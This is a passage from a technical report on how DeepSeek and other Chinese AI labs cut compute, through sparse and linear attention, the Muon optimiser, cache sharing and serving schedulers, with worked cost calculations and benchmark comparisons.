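S(x) and T(x) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token x. If the student gives a token 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.001, that token adds 0.46 to the loss. If the two probabilities are swapped, the term is close to zero. The student therefore learns mainly to avoid tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability.

GRPO gives each answer a single score, while distillation gives the student model a target for every token and doesn't need a group of answers to the same question. But DeepSeek must run the teacher models on everything the student generates, and V4's teachers are specialist models as large as the student. DeepSeek built a scheduler to manage them.

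## Trainable sparse attention, from NSA to DeepSeek-V4.1

Reasoning models write long answers, and agents that use tools build up long histories, so DeepSeek's newest models accept texts of up to a million tokens. Latent attention shrinks what the model stores for each token, but the model still compares every token with all the earlier ones. Sparse attention compares each token with only a small selection of them. Between February 2025 and September 2026, DeepSeek published four sparse attention designs and used the last three in released models.

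### The cost of reading everything

In a text of *n* tokens, each head in a full-attention layer makes about n²/2 comparisons. That is 8.2 billion for 128,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so reading a text about 8 times longer takes 61 times as many comparisons. Writing each token also takes longer as the text grows. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* that at a million tokens, when one system serves many users, reading the cache takes over 94 per cent of the time a full-attention model needs to write a token.

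Most of that reading contributes little, because attention weights concentrate on a small fraction of the text. Researchers first tried to exploit this in models that were already trained, for example by keeping only recent tokens or those that had received large weights so far. Such rules can drop text that a later question needs, and Ho and colleagues link them to poor results on long texts. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two more elaborate methods that need no training, InfLLM and InfiniteHiP, on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. On RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks such as finding planted facts, they scored 45.0 and 79.6 respectively at 32,000 tokens, while a full-attention version of the model scored 94.5. The full-attention version had received extra training, which may explain part of the gap.

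Skipping tokens does not always save time. A chip reads memory fastest in long continuous stretches, so a method that picks scattered tokens loses some of that speed. Finding exactly the most relevant tokens would also require all the comparisons the method is meant to avoid. Fu, Wang and Li (2026) note in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* that real speedups depend on special kernels and cache layouts.

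### Native Sparse Attention

In *Native Sparse Attention*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed an attention layer that a model can use from the start of pre-training. The team came from DeepSeek, Peking University and the University of Washington, and included DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng.

In Native Sparse Attention (NSA), each token reads the text in three ways. A compressed branch summarises every 32 consecutive tokens as one key and one value, moving forward 16 tokens at a time. A selection branch reads 16 blocks of 64 tokens in full, and chooses them by the weights that the token has just given to the summaries. A sliding-window branch reads the most recent 512 tokens. A learned gate then decides how much each branch contributes to the result. For a text of *n* tokens, each new token reads

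n/16 + 16 × 64 + 512 entries

At 65,536 tokens this comes to 5,632 entries, 11.6 times fewer than full attention.

Gradients cannot pass through block selection because each block is either chosen or not. NSA works around this by taking its selection scores from the compressed branch, which also contributes to the output and so receives gradients. The selected tokens lie in contiguous blocks, and heads that share keys and values also share one selection, so a chip can fetch the blocks efficiently in both the forward and backward passes. This speeds up both pre-training and serving.

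Yuan and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models from scratch, one with NSA and one with full attention. Each had 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 270 billion tokens in 8,000-token passages, then on 32,000-token passages. The NSA model scored 0.469 on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, compared with 0.437 for the full-attention model. It also did slightly better on average on general benchmarks. At 64,000 tokens, NSA's attention ran 9 times faster in the forward pass and 6 times faster in the backward pass than a standard fast kernel. The paper's 11.6-fold speedup for generating text is the ratio of entries read, calculated above, not a measured time.

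This was a proper ablation, with one run of each design. The model had a twelfth as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3. *FSA*, a later paper on the same method, points out that NSA's kernel is efficient only when many query heads share each key and value, while most existing models use small groups. The test model had 16 query heads per group, compared with 8 in Llama-3-70B and 4 in Qwen3-4B.

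### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek used a simpler design in V3.2-Exp, which it released in September 2025, and kept it unchanged in V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) as the only change to the architecture of the previous model, V3.1-Terminus. A small component, the lightning indexer, scores every earlier token *s* for the current token *t*:

I(t,s) = Σ_j w(t,j) · ReLU[ q(t,j) · k(s) ]

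Here q(t,j) is the query of indexer head *j*, k(s) is a short key of 128 numbers that all indexer heads share, and w(t,j) is a weight that depends on the current token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a head with no match adds nothing to the score. The model then runs ordinary latent attention over the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

The main attention therefore makes 2,048 comparisons per head for each token, however long the text is. Over 128,000 tokens, that is 262 million comparisons per head instead of 8.2 billion. The indexer still processes all 8.2 billion pairs, but with little computation for each. With 64 heads, it needs 64 × 128 × 2 = 16,384 operations per pair and can run in FP8. When serving users, latent attention needs 128 × (576 + 512) × 2 = 278,528 operations per pair, in 16-bit numbers, to compare 128 heads with each stored vector and average the results.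 *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the main attention's computation as growing in proportion to the length, and the indexer's as still growing with its square but staying modest.

DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model in two stages. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the weights that full attention gave to each token. It then switched on token selection and trained everything together on 944 billion tokens, so that the model could adapt to attending to fewer tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the second stage took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6 per cent of the compute used to pre-train V3. Few labs could devote that much compute to testing one change.

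DeepSeek says it built DSA on latent attention because it was continuing training from an existing model. That probably also explains why DSA lacks NSA's compressed summaries and sliding window. Those separate branches would have needed their own keys, values and gates in every layer, which the existing model had not been trained to use. DSA keeps that model's cache and attention weights and changes only which tokens the model attends to.

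Selecting single tokens also seems to work better than selecting blocks when converting a model that has already learned full attention. Wang and colleagues converted Qwen3-4B to DSA and to MoBA, Moonshot AI's block-based method, using the same data and number of attended tokens. At a context length of 32,000 tokens, the DSA version scored 95.3 on RULER and the MoBA version scored 81.6.

DeepSeek compared V3.2-Exp with V3.1-Terminus on public benchmarks, and most scores rose or fell by a point or two. For example, AIME 2025 rose from 88.4 to 89.3, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 80.7 to 79.9. V3.2-Exp was also trained on many more tokens, which could have made up for any small loss from sparse attention.

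On the day of the release, DeepSeek cut its price per million input tokens from $0.56 to $0.28 and its price per million output tokens from $1.68 to $0.42. The cut shows that DeepSeek expected serving to become cheaper, but it is a poor measure of the savings. The new prices also applied to short prompts, where DSA saves little, and prices depend on competition as well as cost.

### Compression in DeepSeek-V4

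DeepSeek pre-trained V4, released in April 2026, from scratch and this time included summaries and a sliding window. V4 mostly alternates between two kinds of layer, whereas NSA ran its branches side by side in every layer.

Layers with compressed sparse attention (CSA) merge every four tokens into one cache entry. Let x(j) and y(j) be two learned projections of token *j*, each with 512 numbers. The entry for block *i* is

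C(i) = Σ_{j in block i} a(j) ⊙ x(j) + Σ_{j in block i−1} b(j) ⊙ y(j)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and the weights a(j) and b(j) add up to one across the eight tokens involved. The model learns how to set the weights, so it can keep more of an informative token than of a comma. Because each entry also draws on the previous block, a phrase that straddles two blocks is less likely to get lost. The model then applies the DSA indexer to the entries:

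I(t,s) = Σ_h w(t,h) · ReLU[ q(t,h) · K(s) ]

The model compresses four tokens into K(s), a key for block *s*, in the same way. In V4-Pro, the larger model, each token attends to the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. Each entry serves as both key and value for all 128 heads.

Layers with heavily compressed attention (HCA) merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough to scan without an indexer. HCA layers therefore cover the whole text coarsely, while CSA layers retrieve details from selected places.

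Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. Without this window, a token would have no access to its own block, because it cannot read a compressed entry that covers later tokens.

DeepSeek began training V4 with dense attention and switched to sparse attention later. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller model, V4-Flash, used dense attention for its first trillion tokens. After a short warm-up for the indexer, DeepSeek introduced sparse attention when it lengthened the training passages to 64,000 tokens. V4-Pro had a longer dense stage. Passages of a million tokens came last.

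Compression also made some serving techniques harder to use. In speculative decoding, a small component guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. A tree-structured version keeps several alternative guesses, but in V4 each alternative produces different compressed entries, and a rejected guess could contaminate the cache. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (Liu and Li, 2026), from Baidu and Fudan University, describes a version that keeps each branch's entries in temporary storage until the model accepts a path. It raised V4-Flash's output by up to 18.5 per cent over checking a single chain of guesses, but the gains were marginal when the model checked few tokens at a time.

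### The cost of one new token

DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's operations per new token and 10 per cent of its KV cache. DeepSeek's published settings are detailed enough to check the first figure. The table gives the operations for one new token, in billions of FP8 equivalents, so a 16-bit operation counts double and a 4-bit one half. It assumes that V3.2's indexer has 64 heads, like V4's, and that 30 of V4-Pro's 61 layers use CSA.

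| | V3.2, 128,000 tokens | V3.2, 1 million tokens | V4-Pro, 128,000 tokens | V4-Pro, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexer | 128 | 999 | 8 | 61 |
| Attention to selected tokens or entries | 70 | 70 | 16 | 16 |
| Heavily compressed layers | – | – | 16 | 127 |
| Sliding window | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Rest of the model | 74 | 74 | 98 | 98 |
| Total (rounded) | 272 | 1,143 | 142 | 307 |

At a million tokens, the indexer in V3.2 needs 1,000,000 × 16,384 × 61 layers, or 999 billion operations. V4-Pro's indexer needs a sixteenth as many, because it scores a quarter as many entries in half as many layers and uses 4-bit numbers. V4-Pro's total is then 27 per cent of V3.2's, as DeepSeek reports. *Gated Sparse Attention* gives four as the typical number of indexer heads, but with four heads V3.2 would need only about 206 billion operations in total, fewer than V4-Pro, and DeepSeek's figure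 could not be right.

Full latent attention would take about 4,400 billion operations at 128,000 tokens and 34,000 billion at a million. DSA cut the 128,000-token figure 16-fold, and V4's compression roughly halved what was left. Compression matters much more at a million tokens, because the indexer accounts for most of V3.2's work at that length.

V4-Pro's cache is small for similar reasons. A CSA entry takes 576 bytes, with most of its numbers in FP8, and its index key takes another 64 bytes. Four tokens share each entry and key, so each token adds 160 bytes in each of the 30 CSA layers. The HCA layers add a little more, bringing the total to about 5 kilobytes per token, or 5 GB for a million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's latent attention would need 70 GB.

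### Sharing between layers in V4.1-Flash

The indexer's scan still grows with the length of the text, which several 2026 papers identify as the approach's weakness. Ho and colleagues, like Fu and colleagues, object that scoring the whole cache at every step reduces computation by a constant factor but leaves it proportional to the length. Ho's team, from KAIST and Google DeepMind, proposes having the model write down which section of the text it needs next, so that the software can skip the rest. This cut the tokens read per answer by 46 per cent in Google's Gemma-4-31B and 20 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 2.1 points respectively. The team did not compare the method with DSA.

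DeepSeek reduced the scan in another way in V4.1-Flash, which it released in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model drops the heavily compressed layers and lets most layers reuse the work of earlier ones. It has 40 layers. The first two use only the sliding window, and the other 38 run in one of three modes:

| Mode | Layers | Cache entries | Selection of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
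| Full | 4 | Makes its own | Scores them and selects 512 |
| Reindex | 4 | Reuses an earlier layer's | Scores them again with its own query |
| Reuse | 30 | Reuses an earlier layer's | Reuses an earlier layer's |

Every layer still computes its own attention queries and sliding window, so layers that share a selection can weight the selected entries differently.

Only the four Full layers add to the long-range cache, which makes it possible to rebuild DeepSeek's figure of 890 bytes per token. An entry has 512 numbers in 4-bit form, which take 288 bytes with their scaling factors, and its index key takes 68, so the two together need 356 bytes. In three of the Full layers an entry covers two tokens, and in the fourth it covers one:

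3 × 356/2 + 356 = 890

A million tokens then need 0.89 GB, about a quarter of V4-Flash's cache. The 4-bit storage lost a little quality, which DeepSeek calls marginal.

The Reindex layers also avoid scanning the whole text, searching only the 16,384 entries in 2,048 promising blocks of eight that the Full layer below them picks out. This leaves four complete scans per token, three of which cover half as many entries as there are tokens. At a million tokens, these scans take about 10 billion operations, compared with roughly 40 billion for everything else. This matches DeepSeek's report that lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens increases the computation per new token by only a quarter.

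Another change nearly halves the compute needed to process a prompt. The upper 20 layers make their long-range cache entries from the output of layer 20 instead of their own hidden states, so the model can skip those layers for most of the prompt. The layers still need their own sliding windows, and computing these exactly would require running 20 × 128 tokens through them. DeepSeek runs only the last 128, and says the resulting approximation has a negligible effect on answers. The approach builds on YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University.

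DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the first step. It used passages of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion of the model's 45 trillion training tokens, then moved to passages of a million tokens. NSA had shown on a small model, fourteen months before V4, that training with sparse attention from the start could work, but V4 still began with dense attention.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* justifies these savings by the cost of serving agents, whose long histories strain fast memory, disks and the links between them. A lab that cannot freely buy high-bandwidth memory has a stronger reason than most to shrink its cache. The paper also cites several outside designs for sharing caches or selections between layers, so other researchers were working on the same problem.

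*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) offers some evidence that much of the scanning is redundant. It tests versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 that keep between a half and a thirty-second of the original indexing. With an eighth, scores on three long-text benchmarks fell by less than a point, within the margin of error. With a thirty-second, the score on LongBench v2 fell by 29.8 points, or by 5.2 when the reduced indexer was also trained to imitate the original. Keeping half lowered the RULER score by 2.7 points, more than keeping an eighth did, but with so many comparisons, some apparent losses will be chance. All the versions were compared with V3.2 itself, so the test cannot show whether DSA already scored lower than full attention.

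### What the quality tests can compare

DeepSeek compared NSA with a full-attention model of the same size trained on the same data, and DSA with the older model it was converted from. For V4, it compared whole generations of base models on LongBench-V2, a multiple-choice test on long documents. V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 with about a third of the active parameters, but it was also trained on more than twice as many tokens, with longer documents, a new optimiser and different connections between layers.

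The savings in arithmetic are certain because they follow from the formulas. A compute-equivalent gain is harder to state because it requires a comparison at equal quality, and only NSA has been compared this way from the start of training. These results do not rank the three designs or show how much of V4's improvement came from its attention. They also do not establish that V4 performs as well at a million tokens as it would with full attention. Testing that would require an otherwise identical model with full attention, which would need more than a hundred times as many operations for each new token.

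Wang and colleagues, who work at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to a common test. They trained full-attention, MoBA and DSA versions of Qwen3-4B on the same passages of 32,000 tokens, then tested them on texts of up to 2 million. Two standard techniques stretch a model's position encoding beyond the length it trained on. YaRN rescales the rotation angles, and DCA splits the text into chunks and renumbers the positions. The table gives RULER scores:

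| Method | 32,000 tokens | 131,000 | 524,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention with YaRN | 94.5 | 80.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| DSA with YaRN | 95.3 | 80.5 | 18.8 | 6.0 |
| Full attention with DCA | 94.6 | 78.5 | 58.0 | 40.0 |
| DSA with DCA | 95.2 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 36.8 |
| MoBA with DCA | 81.8 | 37.9 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 94.7 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 60.5 |

DSA matched full attention at the length both had trained on, and lost quality at about the same rate beyond it. This suggests the decline comes mainly from unfamiliar distances between tokens, not from the selection. Fu and colleagues describe the same problem, in which selected tokens keep their original positions and rotary encoding can give weight to irrelevant tokens over very long distances. Wang and colleagues' method, which searches the text as a tree, renumbers the selected tokens so that no distance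 exceeds 4,096. But DCA also keeps distances within the trained range, and DSA with DCA still scored 24 points lower at a million tokens, so the renumbering cannot be the whole explanation.

The losses varied by task. At a million tokens, DSA with DCA found a single planted fact every time in the easiest task. In a harder version, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for full attention with DCA. On a task where the model must identify the most common words in the text, DSA scored 22 and full attention 2.5. Each score is based on 16 questions, so the difference between 31 and 56 per cent is four answers.

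The test also differs from DeepSeek's own use of the method in two ways. The DSA versions had an advantage over V3.2 because they could attend to more tokens, 5,888 at the shortest length and about 11,600 at a million, compared with 2,048. But DeepSeek trained V4 and V4.1-Flash on passages of a million tokens, so their training covered the distances at which the Qwen models failed.

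## Efficiency work at other Chinese labs

DeepSeek documents its methods more fully than its rivals, but Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai, Tencent and Huawei have also published ways of saving compute. Most of them give reasons other than a chip shortage, such as the demands of long texts, a lack of good training data or idle servers. These explanations are only weak evidence against scarcity as a motive, since Chinese companies have commercial and political reasons not to dwell on export controls.

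### Moonshot and the Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. Most labs have used AdamW, which keeps two running statistics for each parameter to set its step size. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in the United States in late 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole.

A gradient matrix combines many independent directions of change, each with its own strength. Usually a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so the model keeps learning along those few. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal before it updates the weights:

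M ← μ · M + G

O = orthogonalise(M)

W ← W − η · O

Here G is the new gradient, M a running total of gradients, W the weight matrix and η the learning rate, and μ is usually 0.95. Exact orthogonalisation is slow, so Muon scales M down to get X, then applies this polynomial five times:

X ← 3.4445 · X − 4.7750 · (X · Xᵀ) · X + 2.0315 · (X · Xᵀ)² · X

The polynomial changes the strengths and leaves the directions alone. Two directions with strengths of 0.01 and 0.1 both end up at about 0.7.

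Jordan's version worked on small models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a paper from Moonshot, found that its lead shrank in larger models trained on more tokens, because the weights kept growing. They added weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. They also noticed that the step size depended on the matrix's shape. A matrix whose longer side is 8,192 moved half as far per step as one whose longer side is 2,048. Their rule corrects for this:

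W ← W − η · (0.2 · √(longer side) · O + λ · W)

The factor 0.2 makes the steps about as large as AdamW's, so a lab can keep the learning rate it has already tuned for AdamW.

To measure the saving, Liu and colleagues trained five dense models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with each optimiser. They searched for the best AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, which if anything favoured AdamW. They then fitted a curve to each set of results, with C standing for compute:

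loss with Muon = 2.506 · C^(−0.052)

loss with AdamW = 2.608 · C^(−0.054)

From these curves they concluded that Muon needs about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. But AdamW's curve falls slightly faster, so the same formulas imply that the share Muon needs rises by about 9 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, close to that of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Muon would need between 75 and 80 per cent of AdamW's compute. This extrapolation is shaky because the two exponents differ only in the third decimal place and the models were small. For a run of that size, the 52 per cent figure is also shaky.

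Moonshot also compared the optimisers on Moonlight, a larger model with 16 billion parameters and the architecture of a small test version of DeepSeek-V3. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored higher than the AdamW version on 10 of 11 benchmarks. The gains were largest in programming (37.2 against 29.3 on HumanEval) and negligible on MMLU (60.4 against 60.2). DeepSeek's own small model, trained with AdamW on slightly more tokens, had scored only 53.3 on MMLU. It had the same architecture and optimiser as Moonshot's AdamW version, so the seven-point difference must come from data and training settings. Differences between two labs' models are therefore poor evidence about any single method.

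Other researchers have found savings ranging from similar to much smaller. *Muon* (2025), a study of small models with latent attention and mixtures of experts, found that Muon needed 48 to 52 per cent of the FLOP that AdamW did. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed only 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 to 1.2.

An optimiser that needs fewer tokens does not always train a model faster. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two language models and two image models with both Muon and AdamW from identical starting points. Muon did better in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW led on the language models on equal training time, because the optimiser took more than half the time with the standard Muon code. Muon was also more sensitive to badly chosen settings. Liu and colleagues put the optimiser's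 usual share of training time at 1 to 3 per cent. Batch size probably explains most of the difference, since the optimiser runs once per batch, whatever the batch's size, and large labs use very large batches. When NVIDIA timed the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 256 of its newer chips, Muon was only slightly slower than AdamW.

Moonshot used Muon to train K2, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. *Kimi K2* (2025) identifies the limited supply of high-quality training data as the constraint and presents Muon as a way to learn more from each token. At K2's size, attention scores sometimes grew until training became unstable, so Moonshot's version, MuonClip, scales down the query and key matrices when scores exceed a limit. Moonshot reports training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss.

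Other labs soon adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. DeepSeek switched to Muon for V4, citing both Jordan's work and Moonshot's, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it made convergence faster and training more stable.

### Block attention and linear attention

Moonshot published *MoBA* (mixture of block attention) in February 2025, the same month as DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention. The method divides the text into blocks, compares each token's query with one summary key per block, and applies full attention only within the best-matching blocks. Moonshot reported that it matched full attention on long-text tests while skipping about 95 per cent of the text, and processed prompts up to 6.5 times faster than a standard kernel. The models in Moonshot's tests kept full attention in some layers. In an outside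 test that converted a finished model, Qwen3-4B, the score on RULER fell by 13 points. Moonshot's later flagship models do not use the method.

MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot have all tried linear attention, which avoids storing the earlier tokens at all. Without the softmax step, the attention formula can be rearranged:

Σ_j [ q(i) · k(j) ] · v(j) = [ Σ_j v(j) · k(j)ᵀ ] · q(i)

The bracket on the right is a matrix S that does not depend on the current query, so the model can update it as each token arrives and then discard that token's key and value. With keys and values of 128 numbers, S holds 16,384 numbers per head, as many as full attention would store for 64 tokens. Neither the size of S nor the compute needed to generate each token grows with the length of the text. But a matrix of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text, so the labs mix linear layers with a few that can still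 access individual tokens.

| Model | Released | Linear layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 7 in 8 | Full attention |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 3 in 4 | Full attention with a gate |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | None | Full attention |
| Moonshot Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 3 in 4 | Latent attention |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 of 93 | Latent attention with a gate |
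| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 of 93 | DeepSeek Sparse Attention with a gate |

MiniMax's version, lightning attention, combines a linear formula with code that processes the text in chunks sized to fit the chip's fast memory. In June 2025 MiniMax used the design for a reasoning model, M1, saying it wanted to reduce the computation needed for long answers. It calculated that M1 needed about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's FLOP to generate a million tokens, and somewhat less than half to generate 64,000. It also reported that the reinforcement learning for M1 took 512 H800s three weeks and cost $534,700. The cost is plausible, since 512 chips running for 21 days make about 258,000 GPU-hours, or $516,000 at $2 an hour. The reported cost excludes the pre-training of the base model and all the experiments.

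Four months later MiniMax went back to full attention for M2. Haohai Sun, a MiniMax researcher, explained in a blog post that mixed attention had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time but was worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The software for serving such models was also less mature, and linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic. Sun added that the weaknesses of an efficient design show up only in harder tests on larger models, and that running enough of those tests to get a clear answer takes a lot of compute.

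That last reason suggests that scarcity can hinder efficiency work as well as encourage it. A lab short of chips has more to gain from a form of attention that needs less compute, but it is also less able to test whether it works. MiniMax chose a design that others had already tested and saved compute elsewhere by cutting the active parameters from about 46 billion to 10 billion.

Alibaba reached the opposite decision weeks earlier. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and three quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Alibaba wanted to reduce the compute needed for longer texts and larger models. It reported that Qwen3-Next took 9.3 per cent of the compute of its dense Qwen3-32B to train, and served texts longer than 32,000 tokens about ten times as fast. The training figure is weak evidence about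 attention, because a model with 3 billion active parameters needs about 9.4 per cent of the arithmetic of a 32-billion-parameter one on the same number of tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier Alibaba model with as many active parameters, is a better comparison. Alibaba said Qwen3-Next took less than 80 per cent of its GPU-hours to train, though the two models also differed in other ways. Alibaba kept the mixed design for Qwen3.5, a much larger model released in February 2026.

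Moonshot's Kimi Linear gives cleaner evidence. Its linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which builds on Gated DeltaNet. When a new token arrives, the layer first fades the old matrix, then looks up what it already returns for the new key and corrects only the difference:

S' = S(t−1) with each column multiplied by its own fading factor

S(t) = S' + β · [ v(t) − S' · k(t) ] · k(t)ᵀ

The correction stops values with similar keys from piling up. Gated DeltaNet fades the whole matrix by one factor, while KDA learns a separate factor for each column, so it can forget some kinds of information faster than others. Moonshot trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and compared it with an identically trained model that used latent attention throughout. The mixed model scored higher on every task Moonshot tested. Its KV cache was up to 75 per cent smaller, because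 only one layer in four still stores anything for each token, and it generated tokens up to six times as fast at a million tokens of context. As with most of DeepSeek's ablations, the quality result comes from one lab's test at one modest model size.

In July 2026 Moonshot used KDA in K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the launch post, Moonshot's model team, Kimi (2026), claims an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2. The team attributes this jointly to KDA, new connections between layers, a sparser expert design, and better data and training recipes, but does not define the measure or separate the contributions. K3 still takes a lot of compute to run. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters, more than three times K2's.

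The launch post also contains small signs of limited hardware. Its footnotes show that Moonshot ran one benchmark on H20s where the official version uses H100s, and recalibrated another for the H20. The newsletter genaiassembling reported in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after the launch for lack of compute. The pause does not establish that export controls caused the shortage, because demand for a popular model can exceed any company's server capacity.

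### Serving, caching and training on Ascend chips

Alibaba's most concrete saving came from scheduling rather than model design. Its cloud offers many models, most of them rarely used, yet each occupied its own chips. Alibaba found that 17.7 per cent of the GPUs in its model marketplace handled only 1.35 per cent of requests. With researchers at Peking University, it built Aegaeon, a system that lets up to seven models share a chip. Older schedulers switched models only after finishing a request, which can take a long time if the answer is long. Aegaeon can switch after any token. Alibaba said that in a trial of more than three months, the system cut the number of H20s needed for dozens of models from 1,192 to 213, or by 82 per cent. The gain applies only to rarely used models, because popular models already keep their chips busy.

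Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, from November 2024, reduced the size of the KV cache. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active. Its 80 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes the cache 10 times smaller, and each pair of neighbouring layers shares one cache, which halves it again. Together these give the 95 per cent saving that Tencent reports. The baseline is full attention, which few large models still used by then, so the saving over a model that already grouped its heads is closer to half. Grouped heads and cache sharing between layers both began in the United States, the latter at MIT.

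Huawei worked under the tightest constraint, since its researchers use the company's own Ascend chips. In May 2025 it described Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. After reworking how it split the model and scheduled communication, the team sustained 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed, close to the third of BF16 peak that DeepSeek's H800s sustained for V3. If the chips were 910Bs, 6,000 of them delivered about 85 per cent of the computing speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. Huawei made up for slower chips mostly by using three times as many, rather than by using less compute. Huawei also sells the chips, so the paper served as an advertisement, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the run.

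### Borrowing, and the missing comparison group

Z.ai's recent models combine other labs' inventions. For GLM-5, released in February 2026, Z.ai added DeepSeek Sparse Attention to a nearly finished model and reported that 20 billion tokens of further training were enough to match the original's quality. DeepSeek had used 944 billion tokens for the same step. Z.ai's later GLM-5.3-Flash mixes Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's sparse attention, according to machine-learning writer Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. It also uses DeepSeek's connections between layers, which adapt the hyper-connections that ByteDance researchers had proposed. Hyper-connections replace the single list of numbers passed from layer to layer with several parallel ones. DeepSeek found that they often made deep models unstable, and for V4 it required every row and column in the matrix of weights that mix the parallel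 lists to add up to one.

Moonshot has in turn adopted a method from DeepSeek. K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, keeps K3's KDA layers but replaces the 24 latent attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Because the labs share methods, it is misleading to count each lab's model as a separate response to scarcity. Once DeepSeek has paid for the experiments that establish a method, another lab can adopt it for a fraction of the cost.

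The exchange also crosses borders. Muon and Gated DeltaNet came from American researchers, and Raschka describes K3's expert layer as essentially the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In the other direction, *Complex KDA* extends Moonshot's attention method and used computing time on public European supercomputers, according to its acknowledgements (2026). Jin and colleagues found that company researchers in China and the United States refer to models from both countries in their papers, with only a modest preference for their own country's.

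These cases come from published accounts, and companies publish successes more readily than failures. MiniMax's account of its reversal is a rare exception. The cases also can't be compared with labs of similar skill that had all the chips they wanted, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how their largest models work. Nvidia has published similar methods for its own open models, but nobody can tell from these papers whether Chinese labs make more of these savings than the closed American labs do.

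## How DeepSeek tests ideas on small models before scaling up

DeepSeek's papers describe how the company tested its methods as well as how they work. The company usually tries an idea first in a model with a few billion parameters. If it helps there, DeepSeek tries it in larger models before building it into a major release. The table lists the published steps for six ideas, with model sizes in total parameters.

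| Idea | First published test | Larger tests | Large released model | From paper to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert splitting | 2 billion | 16 and 145 billion | V2, 236 billion (May 2024) | 4 months |
| Latent attention | 16 billion | about 250 billion | V2, 236 billion (May 2024) | Same paper |
| FP8 training | 16 billion | about 230 billion | V3, 671 billion (December 2024) | Same paper |
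| Sparse attention | 27 billion | 671 billion (V3.2-Exp, September 2025) | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion (April 2026) | 14 months |
| Constrained hyper-connections | 3 billion | 9 and 27 billion | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion (April 2026) | 4 months |
| Engram | 3 billion | 5.7, 9.9, 27 and 40 billion | V4.1-Flash, 748 billion (September 2026) | 8 months |

The last column starts from the first paper because DeepSeek does not say when it began the experiments, though it must have been before the paper. The row on sparse attention covers several related designs because DeepSeek changed the method at each step.

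DeepSeek tests different ideas on models of similar size. It tried hyper-connections, Engram and its first sparse attention design on models with 27 billion parameters, 3 to 4 billion of them active, and trained each on 260 to 270 billion tokens. It also tests new ideas on top of older ones. The Engram test models already had latent attention, fine-grained experts, constrained hyper-connections and the Muon optimiser, so the tests measured what Engram added to DeepSeek's latest design.

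### Hyper-connections, from 3 billion parameters to V4

In an ordinary transformer, each attention or feed-forward step F adds its output to the hidden state x that it received:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

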